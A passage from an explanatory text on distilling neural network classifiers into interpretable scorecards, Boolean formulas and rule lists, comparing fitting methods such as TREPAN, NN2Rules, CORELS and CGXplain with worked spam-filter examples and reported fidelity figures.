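In a scorecard, each variable adds points independently, so a link adds the same number of points whatever else the email contains. Scorecards suit decisions in which many weak cues add up and any of them can make up for another, while Boolean formulas suit decisions in which cues matter only in certain combinations.

Such combinations can defeat a scorecard even when each cue only ever counts in one direction. Suppose the network flags an email that has a link and mentions money, or one that has an attachment and asks the recipient to open it:

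(link AND money) OR (attachment AND request)

Swapping cues between the pairs gives two emails that the network delivers, one with a link and a request and the other with an attachment and a mention of money. Each of the four cues again appears once in each set of two emails, so by the same argument about combined totals, no scorecard can match the network exactly. The error is smaller here, since a scorecard with weights of 2, 2, 1 and 1 and a threshold of 4 gets 15 of the 16 inputs right. It misses only the email whose sole cues are an attachment and a request.

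That formula is read-once, meaning no variable appears in it more than once. In a read-once formula, as in a scorecard, turning on a given variable can change the verdict in only one direction. In "If A then B, otherwise C", turning on A can change the verdict in either direction, depending on B and C, so a formula for it must repeat A.

A formula can also contain a veto, a condition that must hold whatever the other variables are. For the tweet about *Twilight* discussed earlier, the Boolean formula that Gao and colleagues fitted gave the same verdict as the scorecard, but it required "bad" and "worse" to be off. The two could disagree on a tweet that contains "bad" and enough positive variables, since the points for those variables can outweigh "bad" in the scorecard, while the formula would still require "bad" to be off.

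The length of a formula depends heavily on who writes it, or on what program does. Audemard and colleagues use a toy classifier that separates common hollyhocks from other roses by four facts. These are deciduous foliage (x1), heart-shaped leaves (x2), large flowers (x3) and a light green stem (x4). Their DNF has 14 literals in four groups. The same classifier needs only five in the form

(x1 AND x2) OR (x1 AND x3 AND x4)

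and four if x1 moves outside the brackets:

x1 AND (x2 OR (x3 AND x4))

It can also be written as a scorecard with weights of 3, 2, 1 and 1 and a threshold of 5. A claim that a network's decisions need a long formula is therefore only as reliable as the attempt to shorten that formula.

Formulas can be shorter still if the writer can name a part and reuse it. The odd-number rule, which took 32,768 groups as a DNF, can be computed by combining the 16 variables one at a time into a running result. At each step, the new result is on if exactly one of the previous result and the next variable is on. This takes four literals to write, so the 15 steps take 60. However, the reader has to keep track of 14 intermediate results that have no everyday meaning. Reuse works better when the repeated part is something like "looks like an invoice", which a person can understand once and then treat as a single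 fact.

### Rule lists with one fact per rule

Rule lists fall between formulas and scorecards, and those with one literal per rule are both. Rivest (1987) introduced them as decision lists in *Learning Decision Lists*. He describes such a list as a general pattern with exceptions, with the exceptions listed first. He also shows that lists whose rules have at most k literals can express every DNF or CNF with at most k literals per group, and every decision tree at most k questions deep.

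A DNF is easy to convert to a decision list. Each AND group becomes a rule that ends in "flag", and a final rule delivers everything else. For a CNF, each rule describes one way to fail a condition and ends in "deliver", and the final rule flags what remains. Rivest also claimed that some decision lists match no DNF or CNF with the same limit of k. Kohavi and Benson (1993) found a mistake in his proof in *Research Note on Decision Lists* and proved a stronger theorem that implies his result.

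Here is a rule list with one literal per rule, and two sets of points that each turn it into a scorecard. Both scorecards flag an email when its points total more than zero.

| Rule | Points by doubling | Smallest whole-number points |
|---|---|---|
| 1. IF known sender THEN deliver | −8 | −3 |
| 2. ELSE IF program attached THEN flag | +4 | +2 |
| 3. ELSE IF newsletter THEN deliver | −2 | −1 |
| 4. ELSE IF link THEN flag | +1 | +1 |
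| 5. ELSE deliver | 0 | 0 |

Doubling always works because each weight exceeds the sum of all the weights below it, so the first rule that applies determines the sign of the total, however many later rules also apply. A rule can also test for an absence, such as NOT link, which a scorecard handles by reversing the sign of the points for a link and adjusting the threshold.

The weights in this example can be smaller than doubling would make them. The weight for a known sender only has to cancel the most that the flagging rules can add, which is 2 + 1 = 3. If the list kept growing at the top, still alternating between "flag" and "deliver", the smallest possible weights would continue 5, 8, 13 and so on, each the sum of the two before it. With 16 facts, the largest weight would be 987, compared with 32,768 under doubling.

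The growth is slower than doubling but still exponential. *Polynomial Threshold Functions for Decision Lists* (2022) treats the general problem. Exponentially large weights are enough to turn any one-literal list into a scorecard, and the alternating list requires weights that large. A list in which every rule ends in "flag" needs only one point per rule.

A 16-rule alternating list is far easier to use than its scorecard. A reader can follow the rules from the top until one applies, whereas in the scorecard their order is only implicit in weights from 1 to 987. Rounding those weights to the nearest hundred, a natural way to tidy a scorecard, would remove the last nine rules by setting their weights to zero.

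### Forms in between

The simplest compromise is an M-of-N rule, which flags an input when at least M of N listed literals hold. Towell and Shavlik extracted such rules from networks in the early 1990s. An M-of-N rule is a scorecard in which every listed literal counts for one point, so it expresses "three out of five" exactly and the reader only has to count. It can't give one literal more weight than another. Like any scorecard, it also can't express "if A then B, otherwise C". Craven's TREPAN avoids this second limit by using M-of-N conditions as the tests in a decision tree, so the result of one count can determine what to count next.

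Kadıoğlu and colleagues put counting inside Boolean formulas. Their software, BoolXAI, adds three operators to AND and OR:

- AtLeast, which holds when k or more of the listed conditions hold
- AtMost, which holds when no more than k of them hold
- Choose, which holds when exactly k of them hold

"Three out of five" becomes a single operator with five literals. Choose goes beyond what a scorecard can do, since "exactly one of A and B" is one of the two missing tables. In one of their examples, an email-like input would have to satisfy exactly two of a, b, c and d, lack e and have f:

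AND(Choose2(a, b, c, d), NOT e, f)

They measure a formula's complexity as the number of literals plus the number of operators, which is 8 here. In a DNF, "exactly two of four" takes six groups of four literals. Adding the other two conditions to every group brings the total to 36 literals.

Kadıoğlu and colleagues tested formulas with one operator and three literals on nine public data sets, on topics such as credit, cancer and customer behaviour. They trained on true labels and measured balanced accuracy, which, like balanced fidelity, averages over the two classes. Scores ranged from 70% to 95%, with a mean of 80%. Five of the nine formulas used a counting operator, and four of those were AtMost1 over three conditions, a formula that would need six literals as a DNF.

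Those short formulas can be harder to read than their size suggests. The one for online shoppers predicts a purchase if at most one of these conditions holds:

- PageValues ≤ 5.55
- PageValues ≤ 0
- BounceRates > 0.025

PageValues and BounceRates are measurements of a visit to the shop's website. A visit that meets the second condition always meets the first as well, so the count is partly an illusion. Working through the cases gives an ordinary rule:

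PageValues > 5.55 OR (PageValues > 0 AND BounceRates ≤ 0.025)

This version has three literals and two operators, for a complexity of 5, and the limit in the experiment was 4. The counting version was chosen because it was one unit shorter, but most people would find this version easier to understand. Counting seems worthwhile when the conditions are separate pieces of evidence, like symptoms on a medical checklist, which Kadıoğlu and colleagues give as an inspiration for AtLeast. In a case study at the investment firm Fidelity, users mostly kept the complexity below 15 and the nesting less than five levels deep.

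A rule list can also use counts. *Decision lists and threshold decision lists* (Anthony, 2002) surveys lists in which each condition is a linear threshold function. To flag only inputs with exactly two of four cues, the list first delivers anything with three or more, then flags anything left with two or more, and delivers the rest. All three rules can use the same count, but if each had its own weights, the reader might have to add up several totals before reaching a verdict.

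The remaining compromise keeps the scorecard but lets it give points to short rules as well as to single variables. RuleFit and generalized linear rule models are two well-known methods for fitting such sums, and RuleFit takes its candidate rules from decision trees. One extra rule is enough to repair the scorecard for "if A then B, otherwise C":

- link: +1
- known sender: −1
- known sender AND program attached: +2

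With a threshold of 1, this scorecard gives the right verdict on all eight inputs. If the sender is a stranger, only a link adds points. If the sender is known, the −1 cancels the link's point, but an attached program raises the total to at least 1.

Weighted rules can express everything that either of the two original forms can. A scorecard is the case in which every rule has one literal. A DNF is the case in which every AND group earns one point and the threshold is 1. Rules can also replace very large weights. *Polynomial Threshold Functions for Decision Lists* shows that the weights needed for a rule list shrink as the scorecard may use ANDs of more variables. In the four-fact list above, the network's "flag" verdicts come from two groups worth one point each:

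- program attached AND NOT known sender
- link AND NOT newsletter AND NOT known sender

The drawback is that a variable's own weight no longer gives its whole effect. In the repaired scorecard, a known sender has a weight of −1, but for an email with a program attached, a known sender changes the total by −1 + 2 = +1. To find a variable's effect, the reader has to check which of the rules containing it apply. This is manageable with three rules, but with 50 overlapping ones it would take much of the work a scorecard was meant to avoid.

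## Fitting rule lists and Boolean formulas

Once the network has labelled a set of queries, a program has to find rules that reproduce those labels. Most such programs balance agreement with the network against length. In the simplest version, the program looks for the formula g with the smallest

cost(g) = (number of queries on which g disagrees with the network) + p × (number of literals in g)

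where p is the price of one literal, measured in disagreements.

### The price of a literal

Suppose the network has labelled 1,000 queries and two formulas are in contention.

| Formula | Disagreements | Fidelity | Cost at p = 5 | Cost at p = 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 literals | 130 | 87% | 130 + 10 = 140 | 130 + 30 = 160 |
| 5 literals | 100 | 90% | 100 + 25 = 125 | 100 + 75 = 175 |

The longer formula has three more literals than the shorter one and 30 fewer disagreements, so the choice between them switches at a penalty of 10 per literal. The longer formula is preferred at a penalty of 5 and the shorter one at a penalty of 15.

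A penalty per literal, counted in disagreements, is meaningful only relative to the number of queries. With 10,000 queries and the same two fidelities, the longer formula would remove 300 disagreements and be chosen at any penalty below 100. The penalty is easier to interpret as a share of the queries. If it is 15 disagreements per 1,000 queries, each literal has to add at least 1.5 percentage points of fidelity.

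The data can't determine the right penalty for length, since it depends on how much length a reader will tolerate. One practical approach is to fit formulas at several penalties and read the best one from each. Some programs penalize each rule, others penalize each literal, and some apply no penalty but exclude anything above a fixed size.

### Growing a tree from queries

Trying every possible set of rules is often too slow, so many programs build one piece by piece. Craven's TREPAN grows a decision tree this way. The tree starts as a single leaf, which gives every input the network's most common label. TREPAN then repeats these steps:

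1. For each leaf, multiply the share of inputs that reach it by the share of those inputs on which its label disagrees with the network. Pick the leaf with the highest product.
2. Top up that leaf with generated queries if it has too few examples.
3. Find the question that best separates the network's classes among those examples. It can be an M-of-N count.
4. Replace the leaf with that question and a new leaf for each answer.

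Suppose 40% of emails reach leaf A, which mislabels 20% of them, and 10% reach leaf B, which mislabels 40% of them. The products are 0.08 and 0.04, so TREPAN splits leaf A. Although leaf A mislabels a smaller share of its emails, a perfect split there would correct 8% of all emails, compared with 4% at leaf B.

The tree stops growing when it reaches the user's size limit or when each remaining leaf almost certainly contains a single class. Each path from the top to a leaf is then a rule, so a tree with 12 leaves gives 12 rules.

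TREPAN is greedy, meaning that it commits to one question at a time and never goes back to change an earlier one. Greedy programs can miss a combination of conditions if none of the conditions helps by itself. *CGXPLAIN* (Hemker, Shams and Jamnik, 2023) shows this weakness in two other greedy learners, using a data set in which each input consists of ten random numbers between 0 and 1. The label depends on whether exactly one of the first two numbers is above a half, so neither number alone helps predict it. The tree learner C5, fitted to the network's labels, stopped at a single rule with 53.0% fidelity. RIPPER, which adds rules one at a time, reached 53.5%. A method that optimised the whole set of rules together reached 92.4%, with an average of 3.6 rules.

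### Taking the network apart

Unlike TREPAN, which uses only the network's outputs, *NN2Rules* (Lal and Mithal, 2022) uses the network's weights to derive rules that match it on every possible input. The inputs must be categorical, so Lal and Mithal first sort any measurements into bins. Their networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output their weighted sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise.

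A toy network shows how this works. It predicts whether a tomato is ripe from its colour (red or yellow) and its size (small, medium or big). It has two hidden units:

first = ReLU(4·red + 1·yellow + 1·small + 2·medium + 2·big − 5)

second = ReLU(3·red + 2·yellow + 2·small + 3·medium + 3·big − 5)

The network predicts "ripe" when the two outputs add up to at least 1.

| Tomato | First unit | Second unit | Total | Prediction |
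|---|---|---|---|---|
| red, small | 0 | 0 | 0 | not ripe |
| red, medium or big | 1 | 1 | 2 | ripe |
| yellow, any size | 0 | 0 | 0 | not ripe |

Most data sets, unlike the six kinds of tomato, allow far too many combinations to list, so NN2Rules searches for partial descriptions that determine whether a unit is on. For example, "yellow" is enough to turn off the first unit, because a yellow tomato can score at most 1 + 2 − 5 = −2 there. Wherever a description fixes which units are on, each unit's output is either zero or a weighted sum of the inputs. The next layer therefore also computes weighted sums of the inputs, so the method can repeat the analysis layer by layer up to the output. For the tomatoes, it produces two rules, "red AND big" and "red AND medium", and classifies all other tomatoes as unripe.

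The full list always has 100% fidelity, but it can be very long. Lal and Mithal applied the method to four small networks, each with hidden layers of six and three units, and counted the rules for the positive class. They then shortened each list by dropping every rule that matched no training example.

| Data set | Rules in full list | Rules after shortening | Fidelity after shortening | Fidelity on the network's mistakes |
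|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income | 12,802 | 553 | 99.2% | 98.2% |
| Contraception | 2,064 | 134 | 95.9% | 93.3% |
| Nursery admissions | 280 | 242 | 98.5% | 53.1% |
| Cars | 182 | 163 | 94.5% | 53.8% |

The 12,802 rules are too many for a person to read. A list with one rule for each distinct positive case in the income training data would have 1,793, about a seventh as many. Shortening removed 96% of that network's rules and reduced fidelity by only 0.8 percentage points.

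The cars list is more worrying because dropping only 19 rules left it reproducing about half of the network's mistakes. The dropped rules cover combinations absent from the training data, where a network is presumably more likely to go wrong. A simplified TREPAN that made no extra queries had slightly higher overall fidelity on cars, at 95.1%, but reproduced only 38.5% of the mistakes. The evidence is weak because the percentages of mistakes reproduced are consistent with only 13 mistakes in the cars test set.

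Part of the length comes from how NN2Rules combines rules. It uses the features in a fixed order, and a rule can include a feature only if it also includes all the earlier ones. Either two rules then contradict each other or one extends the other, which makes them quick to combine. But this splits a simple rule into many longer ones. The cars data has six features, and the first five allow 432 combinations of values, so if a network's decision depended only on the sixth, the list would need 432 versions of the same rule. Even the two tomato rules could merge into "red AND NOT small". Lal and Mithal acknowledge the problem and suggest looking for better feature orders.

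### Using ordinary rule learners

Any program that learns rules from labelled examples can distill a network, unmodified, if the network supplies the labels. Hemker and colleagues used C5 and RIPPER this way. They also ran one rule learner on both the network's labels and the true labels. On their four real data sets, the rules learned from the network's labels had 0.6 to 4.7 percentage points higher fidelity. Gao and colleagues found a smaller difference with their scorecards, which kept the network's variables in both cases.

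This lets distillation draw on decades of work on rule learning, including methods that can prove their answer is the best possible. One is CORELS, short for Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists, which produced Rudin's rule list for Broward County. CORELS takes a fixed pool of conditions and searches for the best ordered list, penalizing each rule rather than each literal. Sixteen variables give 512 conditions of one or two literals, which can form about 133 million ordered lists of three rules and about 35 trillion of five.

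CORELS avoids most of this work by proving that large groups of lists can't beat the best one found so far. Suppose a list's penalty is its number of disagreements plus 15 for each rule, and the best list so far has three rules and 90 disagreements, for a penalty of 90 + 45 = 135. If the first two rules of another list give 110 queries the wrong verdict, later rules can't change those verdicts. Every list that starts with those two rules must therefore have a penalty of at least 110 + 30 = 140, and the program can discard them all at once. It can also discard any list containing a rule that decides fewer than 15 queries, because deleting that rule would remove 15 from the penalty and add fewer than 15 new disagreements.

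If the search finishes, CORELS has proved that no other list has a lower objective value for those queries, that pool of conditions and that penalty. The proof doesn't cover new inputs or conditions left out of the pool. Rudin's list has three rules and a default, but no fidelity figure, because CORELS fitted it to arrest records. Running the same search on COMPAS's labels, such as high and low risk, would distill COMPAS.

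### Optimising a whole formula at once

A similar search is possible for DNF formulas. *Optimizing Sparse Boolean Rule Networks using Mixed Integer Linear Programming* (Pammer, Fürnkranz and Sinnl, 2026) formulates it as an integer programme, a set of linear equations and inequalities in which some unknowns must be whole numbers. The user fixes the number of AND groups. For each group and each literal, an unknown equal to 0 or 1 shows whether the group contains the literal. With 32 literals and three groups, there are 96 of these unknowns.

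The constraints connect these choices to the labels. With a network's labels in place of the true ones that Pammer and colleagues used, they would work as follows:

- If the network flags a query, at least one group must contain no literal that is false for that query. Otherwise the query counts as a disagreement.
- If the network delivers a query, every group must contain at least one literal that is false for it. Otherwise the query counts as a disagreement.

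A general-purpose solver then minimises the number of disagreements plus a penalty for each literal. Unlike a greedy learner, it adjusts all the groups together, so it can use a weaker first group if that allows a better second one.

The formulation greatly affects speed. On 20 artificial data sets, each with ten features and 1,024 examples, the first version averaged 90.6% accuracy after two minutes, while a version with fewer unknowns and constraints averaged 97.7%. On nine public data sets, with time limits of 30 seconds to two hours, the improved version averaged 99.0% accuracy, compared with 94.3% for RIPPER. Several of these data sets have exact logical answers, which favours a search for exact rules. The largest gap was on monk-2, an artificial puzzle in which the label depends on whether exactly two of six conditions hold. The integer programme scored 100% on it and RIPPER scored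 73.5%. These are accuracies on true labels, so they don't measure how faithfully the method would copy a network.

The solver can prove that a formula is optimal only if it has time to finish. Pammer and colleagues also tried a census data set with more than 48,000 people and 130 yes-or-no features. After 15 minutes, accuracy was 76.07%, the same as predicting the lower income band for everyone. After two hours it was 80.28%. Starting from RIPPER's solution raised the two-hour figure to 85.17%, and randomly removing 70% of the literals that RIPPER had not used raised it to 85.52%. With literals removed, the solver can no longer guarantee the best formula overall, because that formula may need one of the removed literals.

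The price in this objective is also lower than someone seeking a readable formula might expect. It is

p = α · √n / √m

for n examples and m features, and automatic tuning set α to 0.06. With 1,000 examples and 16 features, a literal costs 0.06 × 31.6 / 4, or about half a disagreement. At that price, the five-literal formula in the first example would easily win. The tuning chose a value that helps predict new data, which needn't be a value that suits a reader.

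The programme's objective also penalises groups it doesn't need. An AND group with no literals holds for every input, so leaving one empty would flag everything. The solver instead fills spare groups with copies of the shortest rule, which the user deletes afterwards, but the objective still penalises the copies. With 20 groups, a single two-literal rule receives the same penalty as 20 different two-literal rules, so the penalty gives no reason to prefer the single rule. Someone who wants a short formula should set a small number of groups from the start.

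### Generating rules as they are needed

Column generation is another way to optimise a DNF. With 16 variables, an AND group can contain each variable, contain its negation or leave it out, which allows 3^16, or about 43 million, groups. Column generation considers only the promising ones:

1. Start with a few groups and find the best mix of them by linear programming, which allows fractions such as half a group.
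2. From the solution, calculate how much the cost would change for each query that a new group covered.
3. Find the new group whose total saving most exceeds its own price, and add it to the collection.
4. Repeat until no new group would lower the cost, then choose whole groups from the collection.

If step 3 considers every possible group, no formula can have a lower objective value than the final fractional mix. The difference between the mix's objective value and the chosen formula's is therefore the most that the chosen formula could be improved.

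CGXplain, the method of Hemker and colleagues, uses column generation with one penalty per rule and another per literal. The simple version only fits rules to the network's labels. A second version then tries to improve these rules using the hidden layers. For each layer, it learns rules on the activations to predict where the first set of rules disagrees with the network. It translates each activation rule by searching for the combination of input conditions that best reproduces it. The translation is imperfect, so the method keeps a translated rule only if adding it raises fidelity.

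The next table gives the fidelity of both versions, with the average number of rules in brackets. RIPPER learned from the network's labels, and ECLAIRE is an earlier method that also extracts rules from hidden layers.

| Data set | CGXplain, labels only | CGXplain, hidden layers | ECLAIRE | RIPPER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly one of two | 92.4% (3.6) | 92.4% (3.6) | 91.4% (87) | 53.5% (7.4) |
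| Telescope signals | 90.4% (5.0) | 91.5% (7.4) | 87.4% (392) | 91.9% (152) |
| Breast cancer receptors | 93.7% (4.2) | 94.7% (5.9) | 94.7% (48) | 86.5% (22) |
| Breast cancer tissue | 89.1% (5.2) | 89.6% (6.8) | 89.4% (30) | 86.7% (14) |
| Home loans | 91.1% (3.6) | 92.4% (5.1) | 66.5% (161) | 88.8% (99) |

On the telescope data, RIPPER scored 0.4 percentage points higher than CGXplain but used 152 rules to CGXplain's seven. Greedy learners often produce long lists like this because they can keep adding rules that each cover a few leftover examples, without revising the earlier ones.

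The hidden layers helped less, adding between 0 and 1.3 points. Hemker and colleagues found the largest gain on home loans, where the network was only just over 70% accurate, and suggested that hidden layers are most useful for hard tasks. Five data sets are a small sample for showing such a pattern, and the half-point gain on breast cancer tissue was much smaller than the variation between test runs.

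The ECLAIRE result on home loans looks like a misprint. Hemker and colleagues report that its rules had a fidelity of 66.5% and an accuracy of 84.9%, although the accuracy of the network and every version of CGXplain was close to 70%. If the two figures were swapped, ECLAIRE's accuracy was a more believable 66.5% and its fidelity was 84.9%, which is still lower than CGXplain's but by much less.

### Searching only small formulas

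J-Miner limits the size of the formula, so it doesn't need to set a penalty for size. Gao and colleagues search AND/OR trees with at most five literals and a depth of at most three, in which each of the 16 variables may appear only once. They count formulas that differ only in the order or grouping of their parts as one, such as "cash AND click" and "click AND cash". This leaves at most about 68 million distinct formulas. For tasks with two classes, the program keeps the formula with the highest fidelity on the queries.

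A computer could check all 68 million, but Gao and colleagues don't claim that their search was exhaustive, so there is no proof that their formulas are the best available. On the two-class tasks, the formulas' fidelity on new messages ranged from 69.3% to 98.0%. A fixed limit guarantees a short formula, but the program would still add a fifth literal that corrected only one query out of 2,400. A penalty of just two disagreements per literal would exclude it.

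NeuroRule, by contrast, starts with almost no restrictions. Kodavanti and colleagues evolve a population of 100 rule sets over 200 generations. In each generation, rule sets that match the network on more inputs are more likely to become parents. Their offspring combine rules from two parents, or merge the conditions of rules that predict the same class. Random mutations can change a threshold, add or remove a condition, reorder the rules or switch the default class. The program rejects mutations that produce contradictions, such as "age under 20 AND age over 30", or redundant conditions, such as "age under 20 AND age under 15".

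When fidelity was the only goal, the rule sets averaged between 39 and 197 conditions across nine experiments on medical data, because unnecessary conditions were not penalized. Kodavanti and colleagues then added a second goal, to have as few conditions as possible. The program keeps a rule set if no other is better on one goal without being worse on the other, rather than applying a penalty for each condition. The averages fell to between 1.5 and 13.9 conditions.

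The loss of fidelity could be small. In the breast cancer experiment with the perfectly accurate network, the average number of conditions fell from 38.6 to 1.5 and fidelity stayed at 94.7%. The researchers chose each run's final rule set by its accuracy on the same kind of data they report results on, which may inflate the figures slightly. Even so, at least 37 of those 39 conditions seem to have added nothing. The evolutionary search may not find the best rule set, and Kodavanti and colleagues acknowledge that results vary with chance.

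The main fitting methods differ in how much of the search space they cover and what they can promise.

| Method | What it searches | Guarantee | Typical size |
|---|---|---|---|
| TREPAN | trees, one question at a time | none | set by the user |
| NN2Rules | regions in which the network is linear | 100% fidelity for the full list | 182 to 12,802 rules |
| CORELS | ordered lists from a fixed pool of conditions | lowest cost, if it finishes | 3 rules for Broward County |
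| Integer programme | DNFs with a fixed number of groups | lowest cost, if it finishes | set by the user, up to 20 groups on artificial data |
| CGXplain | AND groups, added when they lower the cost | same rules on every run | 4 to 7 rules |
| J-Miner | formulas that use each variable once | none | at most 5 literals |
| NeuroRule | rule sets of any length | none | 1.5 to 13.9 conditions with the second goal |

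### Signs of a bad fit

When a rule list is too long, the first thing to check is how many queries each rule decides. Rules that decide only one or two probably fit only particular examples, and a larger penalty per rule will remove them. Before removing them, it's worth calculating fidelity separately on the network's known mistakes, because the cars list's overall fidelity still looked good after it lost the rules that explained many of those mistakes.

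Different runs can also produce different rules. Random search is one cause, and rerunning the program with a new random seed will reveal it. When Hemker and colleagues did this with the network and data held fixed, CGXplain returned identical rules each time, while ECLAIRE's rules changed. But identical output from the same queries doesn't show that the rules are the only good explanation. Two formulas that each disagree with the network on 100 of 1,000 queries have the same fidelity, yet they can disagree with each other on as many as 200. If the program always returns the same one, the user never sees the other. Refitting the rules on a different sample of queries is a better test, because formulas with nearly equal fidelity will often change rank.

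When two formulas fit equally well, the choice between them can depend on which features the network uses. Hemker and colleagues ranked the features by their importance in the rules from CGXplain and ECLAIRE, then compared these rankings with those from two methods that explain the network's individual decisions. CGXplain's rankings agreed better than ECLAIRE's on every data set. The two explanation methods are also approximations, so the agreement is only supporting evidence.

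Overlapping rules cause no trouble in a DNF, because every group leads to the same verdict. When rules lead to different verdicts, a rule list follows the first one that applies. NeuroRule instead gives each rule a coefficient and adds up the coefficients for each class, so two rules for "healthy" with coefficients of 0.4 and 0.3 would outweigh one for "ill" with a coefficient of 0.6. That makes it partly a scorecard, and someone who stops reading at the first rule that applies could predict the wrong verdict.

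J-Miner has a similar problem when there are more than two classes. Gao and colleagues fit a separate formula for each class, so an input can satisfy several of them or none. For each class, they estimate how often the network predicted that class when its formula gave the same result as it does for the current input, and pick the class with the highest estimate. If many inputs need this tie-break, the formulas describe less of the decision than they appear to.

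If one class is rare, a default rule that always predicts the other class can agree with the network on nearly every example. Suppose the network flags 50 emails out of 1,000, and the program minimizes a total penalty of 1 per disagreement with the network plus 15 per literal. Delivering every email gives 95% fidelity and a penalty of 50. A four-literal formula that catches 40 of the flagged emails with no false alarms has 99% fidelity but a penalty of 10 + 60 = 70, so the program selects the default rule. A low enough penalty per literal, or a high enough penalty for missing a flagged email, would reverse this.

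This can be hard to spot, as the breast cancer tissue data show. The rarer tumour type makes up 8.7% of the samples, so always predicting the common type would be about 91.3% accurate. None of the rule sets that Hemker and colleagues compared on those data was that accurate, although most had a fidelity of 87% to 90%. Fidelity for each class, and the share of inputs that the default decides, would show whether the rules captured anything about the rarer type.

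The form of the rules may also exclude what the network does. J-Miner allows each variable only once, so it can't express "if A then B, otherwise C", where A is a known sender, B an attached program and C a link. One of the closest formulas it can find is

(A AND B) OR C

which wrongly flags known senders who send a link without a program. Grouping the disagreements by their variable values helps to identify the cause. If the network consistently delivers those emails and the formula consistently flags them, the variables are adequate and the form is too restrictive. If the network flags some and delivers others, the variables are missing something that it uses. Allowing A to appear twice fixes the first problem with one extra literal, but the second needs a new variable.

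## Fitting a sparse scorecard

A scorecard's weights can change by any amount, so a program can improve them gradually, unlike the literals in a Boolean formula, which are either present or absent. The standard method is logistic regression, a statistical method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes. To distil a network, the program fits the regression to predict the network's labels.

The scorecard's total for an email is

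z = b + w₁c₁ + … + w_K c_K

where each c is 1 if that variable is on and 0 if it is off, each w is a weight, and b is a constant known as the intercept. The scorecard flags the email when z is above zero, so the intercept now does the work of the threshold. Logistic regression also converts the total into a probability, 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). A total of 0 means 50%, and a total of 2 means 88%.

### What the fit minimises

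For its two-class tasks, J-Miner chooses the weights and intercept with the smallest value of

(sum over queries of α · log(1 + e^(−y·z))) + (λ/2) · (w₁² + … + w_K²)

where y is +1 if the network flags the query and −1 if it delivers it.

The logarithm is the log loss. For an email that the network flags, it is 0.13 at a total of 2, 0.69 at a total of 0 and 2.13 at a total of −2. Because it changes smoothly, the program can always calculate which small change to the weights would help, which it can't do from a plain count of disagreements. But lowering the log loss doesn't always raise fidelity. One flagged email with a total of −6 adds 6.0 to the sum, more than eight emails exactly on the threshold, so the fit may get several close decisions wrong to reduce the loss from one large miss.

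An email's class weight α is the total number of queries divided by twice the number in its class. If the network flags 100 of 1,000 queries, each flagged email has a weight of 5 and each delivered one a weight of 0.56, so the two classes have equal total weight. This stops the fit from producing a scorecard that delivers every email. One missed flag also counts as much as nine false alarms, which favours balanced fidelity over ordinary fidelity.

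The last term penalises large weights. Gao and colleagues set λ to 1 and leave the intercept out of the penalty. Without the penalty, the weights would grow indefinitely if a scorecard could reproduce every label, because doubling them all would leave the classifications unchanged and lower the log loss. A perfect fit is more likely with a network's labels than with real outcomes, which usually contain some randomness. With 2,400 queries, the penalty is light. A weight of 2 adds 2 to the objective, about as much as the log loss from three queries that score exactly at the threshold.

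### Labels or probabilities

Many networks output a probability along with the label, and the scorecard can learn from that instead. If the network's probability of spam is q and the scorecard's is p, the loss for one email becomes

−q · log(p) − (1 − q) · log(1 − p)

Fitting to labels is the special case in which every q is rounded to 0 or 1. Rounding discards the difference between an email that the network flags at 51% and one it flags at 99%. If the network's log-odds, log(q / (1 − q)), are exactly a weighted sum of 16 variables plus an intercept, the probabilities from 17 suitable queries are enough to solve for the weights and the intercept.

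Fitting a scorecard to the network's probabilities can also lower fidelity. Suppose three emails have the same variable values, and the network gives them probabilities of 55%, 55% and 10%, so it flags the first two and delivers the third. A scorecard that matches their 40% average delivers all three and agrees with the network once. A scorecard fitted to the network's labels flags all three and agrees twice. Labels therefore suit someone who wants to reproduce the network's decisions, and probabilities suit someone who also wants the scorecard's total to track the network's confidence. Gao and colleagues fitted their scorecards to labels and used probabilities only to train separate text models, so their results don't show which works better for a scorecard.

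### Getting down to a few variables

A squared penalty shrinks weights but almost never makes them exactly zero, because the square of a weight near zero is so small that even a slight improvement in fit outweighs it. An L1 penalty adds up the absolute values of the weights, so it grows at the same rate however small a weight is, and a variable that improves the fit too little gets a weight of zero.

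A simplified case shows the difference. Suppose a variable's best weight without a penalty is a, and choosing w instead costs ½(w − a)². With a penalty strength of 0.5, the two penalties give:

| Weight without a penalty | Squared penalty | L1 penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 1.33 | 1.5 |
| 0.3 | 0.20 | 0 |

The L1 penalty removes the weak variable but also takes 0.5 off the strong one's weight. Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2022), in *FasterRisk*, argue that this is a serious problem for very short scorecards, because a penalty strong enough to remove most variables also distorts the weights of the rest. Refitting the remaining variables without the penalty would undo the shrinkage but wouldn't correct a bad choice of variables. Ustun, Tracà and Rudin (2013), in *Supersparse Linear Integer Models for Predictive Scoring Systems*, write that methods such as the lasso, which uses the L1 penalty,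 aim mainly at accuracy and don't produce whole-number weights.

The most direct approach is to cap the number of variables without limiting the size of their weights. This is hard to do exactly because there are so many possible subsets. J-Miner's smallest pool has 521 candidates, and there are about 10^30 ways to choose 16 of them. J-Miner avoids the search by fitting weights only to its 16 top-ranked candidates. This ranking is what keeps its scorecards short, since the squared penalty would have kept hundreds of small weights.

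### From weights to whole points

Fitted weights such as 1.37 and −0.62 are awkward to add up by hand, so the next step is to turn them into whole numbers. Simply rounding them can remove every variable from the scorecard. Suppose three cues have weights of 0.4 each and the intercept is −1.0. This scorecard flags an email only when all three cues are present, for a total of 0.2. Rounding changes each weight to 0 and leaves the intercept at −1, so the scorecard never flags an email.

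Multiplying everything by the same positive number before rounding doesn't change any verdict, because it can't change the sign of a total. The choice of multiplier matters once rounding follows:

| Multiplier | Weights and intercept | After rounding | Total with two cues | Total with three cues | Same decisions? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4, 0.4, 0.4, −1.0 | 0, 0, 0, −1 | −1 | −1 | no |
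| 2 | 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, −2.0 | 1, 1, 1, −2 | 0 | 1 | yes |
| 3 | 1.2, 1.2, 1.2, −3.0 | 1, 1, 1, −3 | −1 | 0 | no |
| 5 | 2.0, 2.0, 2.0, −5.0 | 2, 2, 2, −5 | −1 | 1 | yes |

Multiplying by 5 preserves the decisions exactly because it leaves nothing to round. Multiplying by 2 also preserves them and gives smaller points, but multiplying by 3 produces a scorecard that never flags anything. Since a larger multiplier isn't always safer, a program has to try several and check each result.

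Rounding can remove every variable on real data too. *Learning Optimized Risk Scores* (Ustun and Rudin, 2016) describes a model that predicts who will open a bank account after a marketing call. Plain rounding removed all of the model's variables, so all 41,188 people got the same total.

### Searching for points directly

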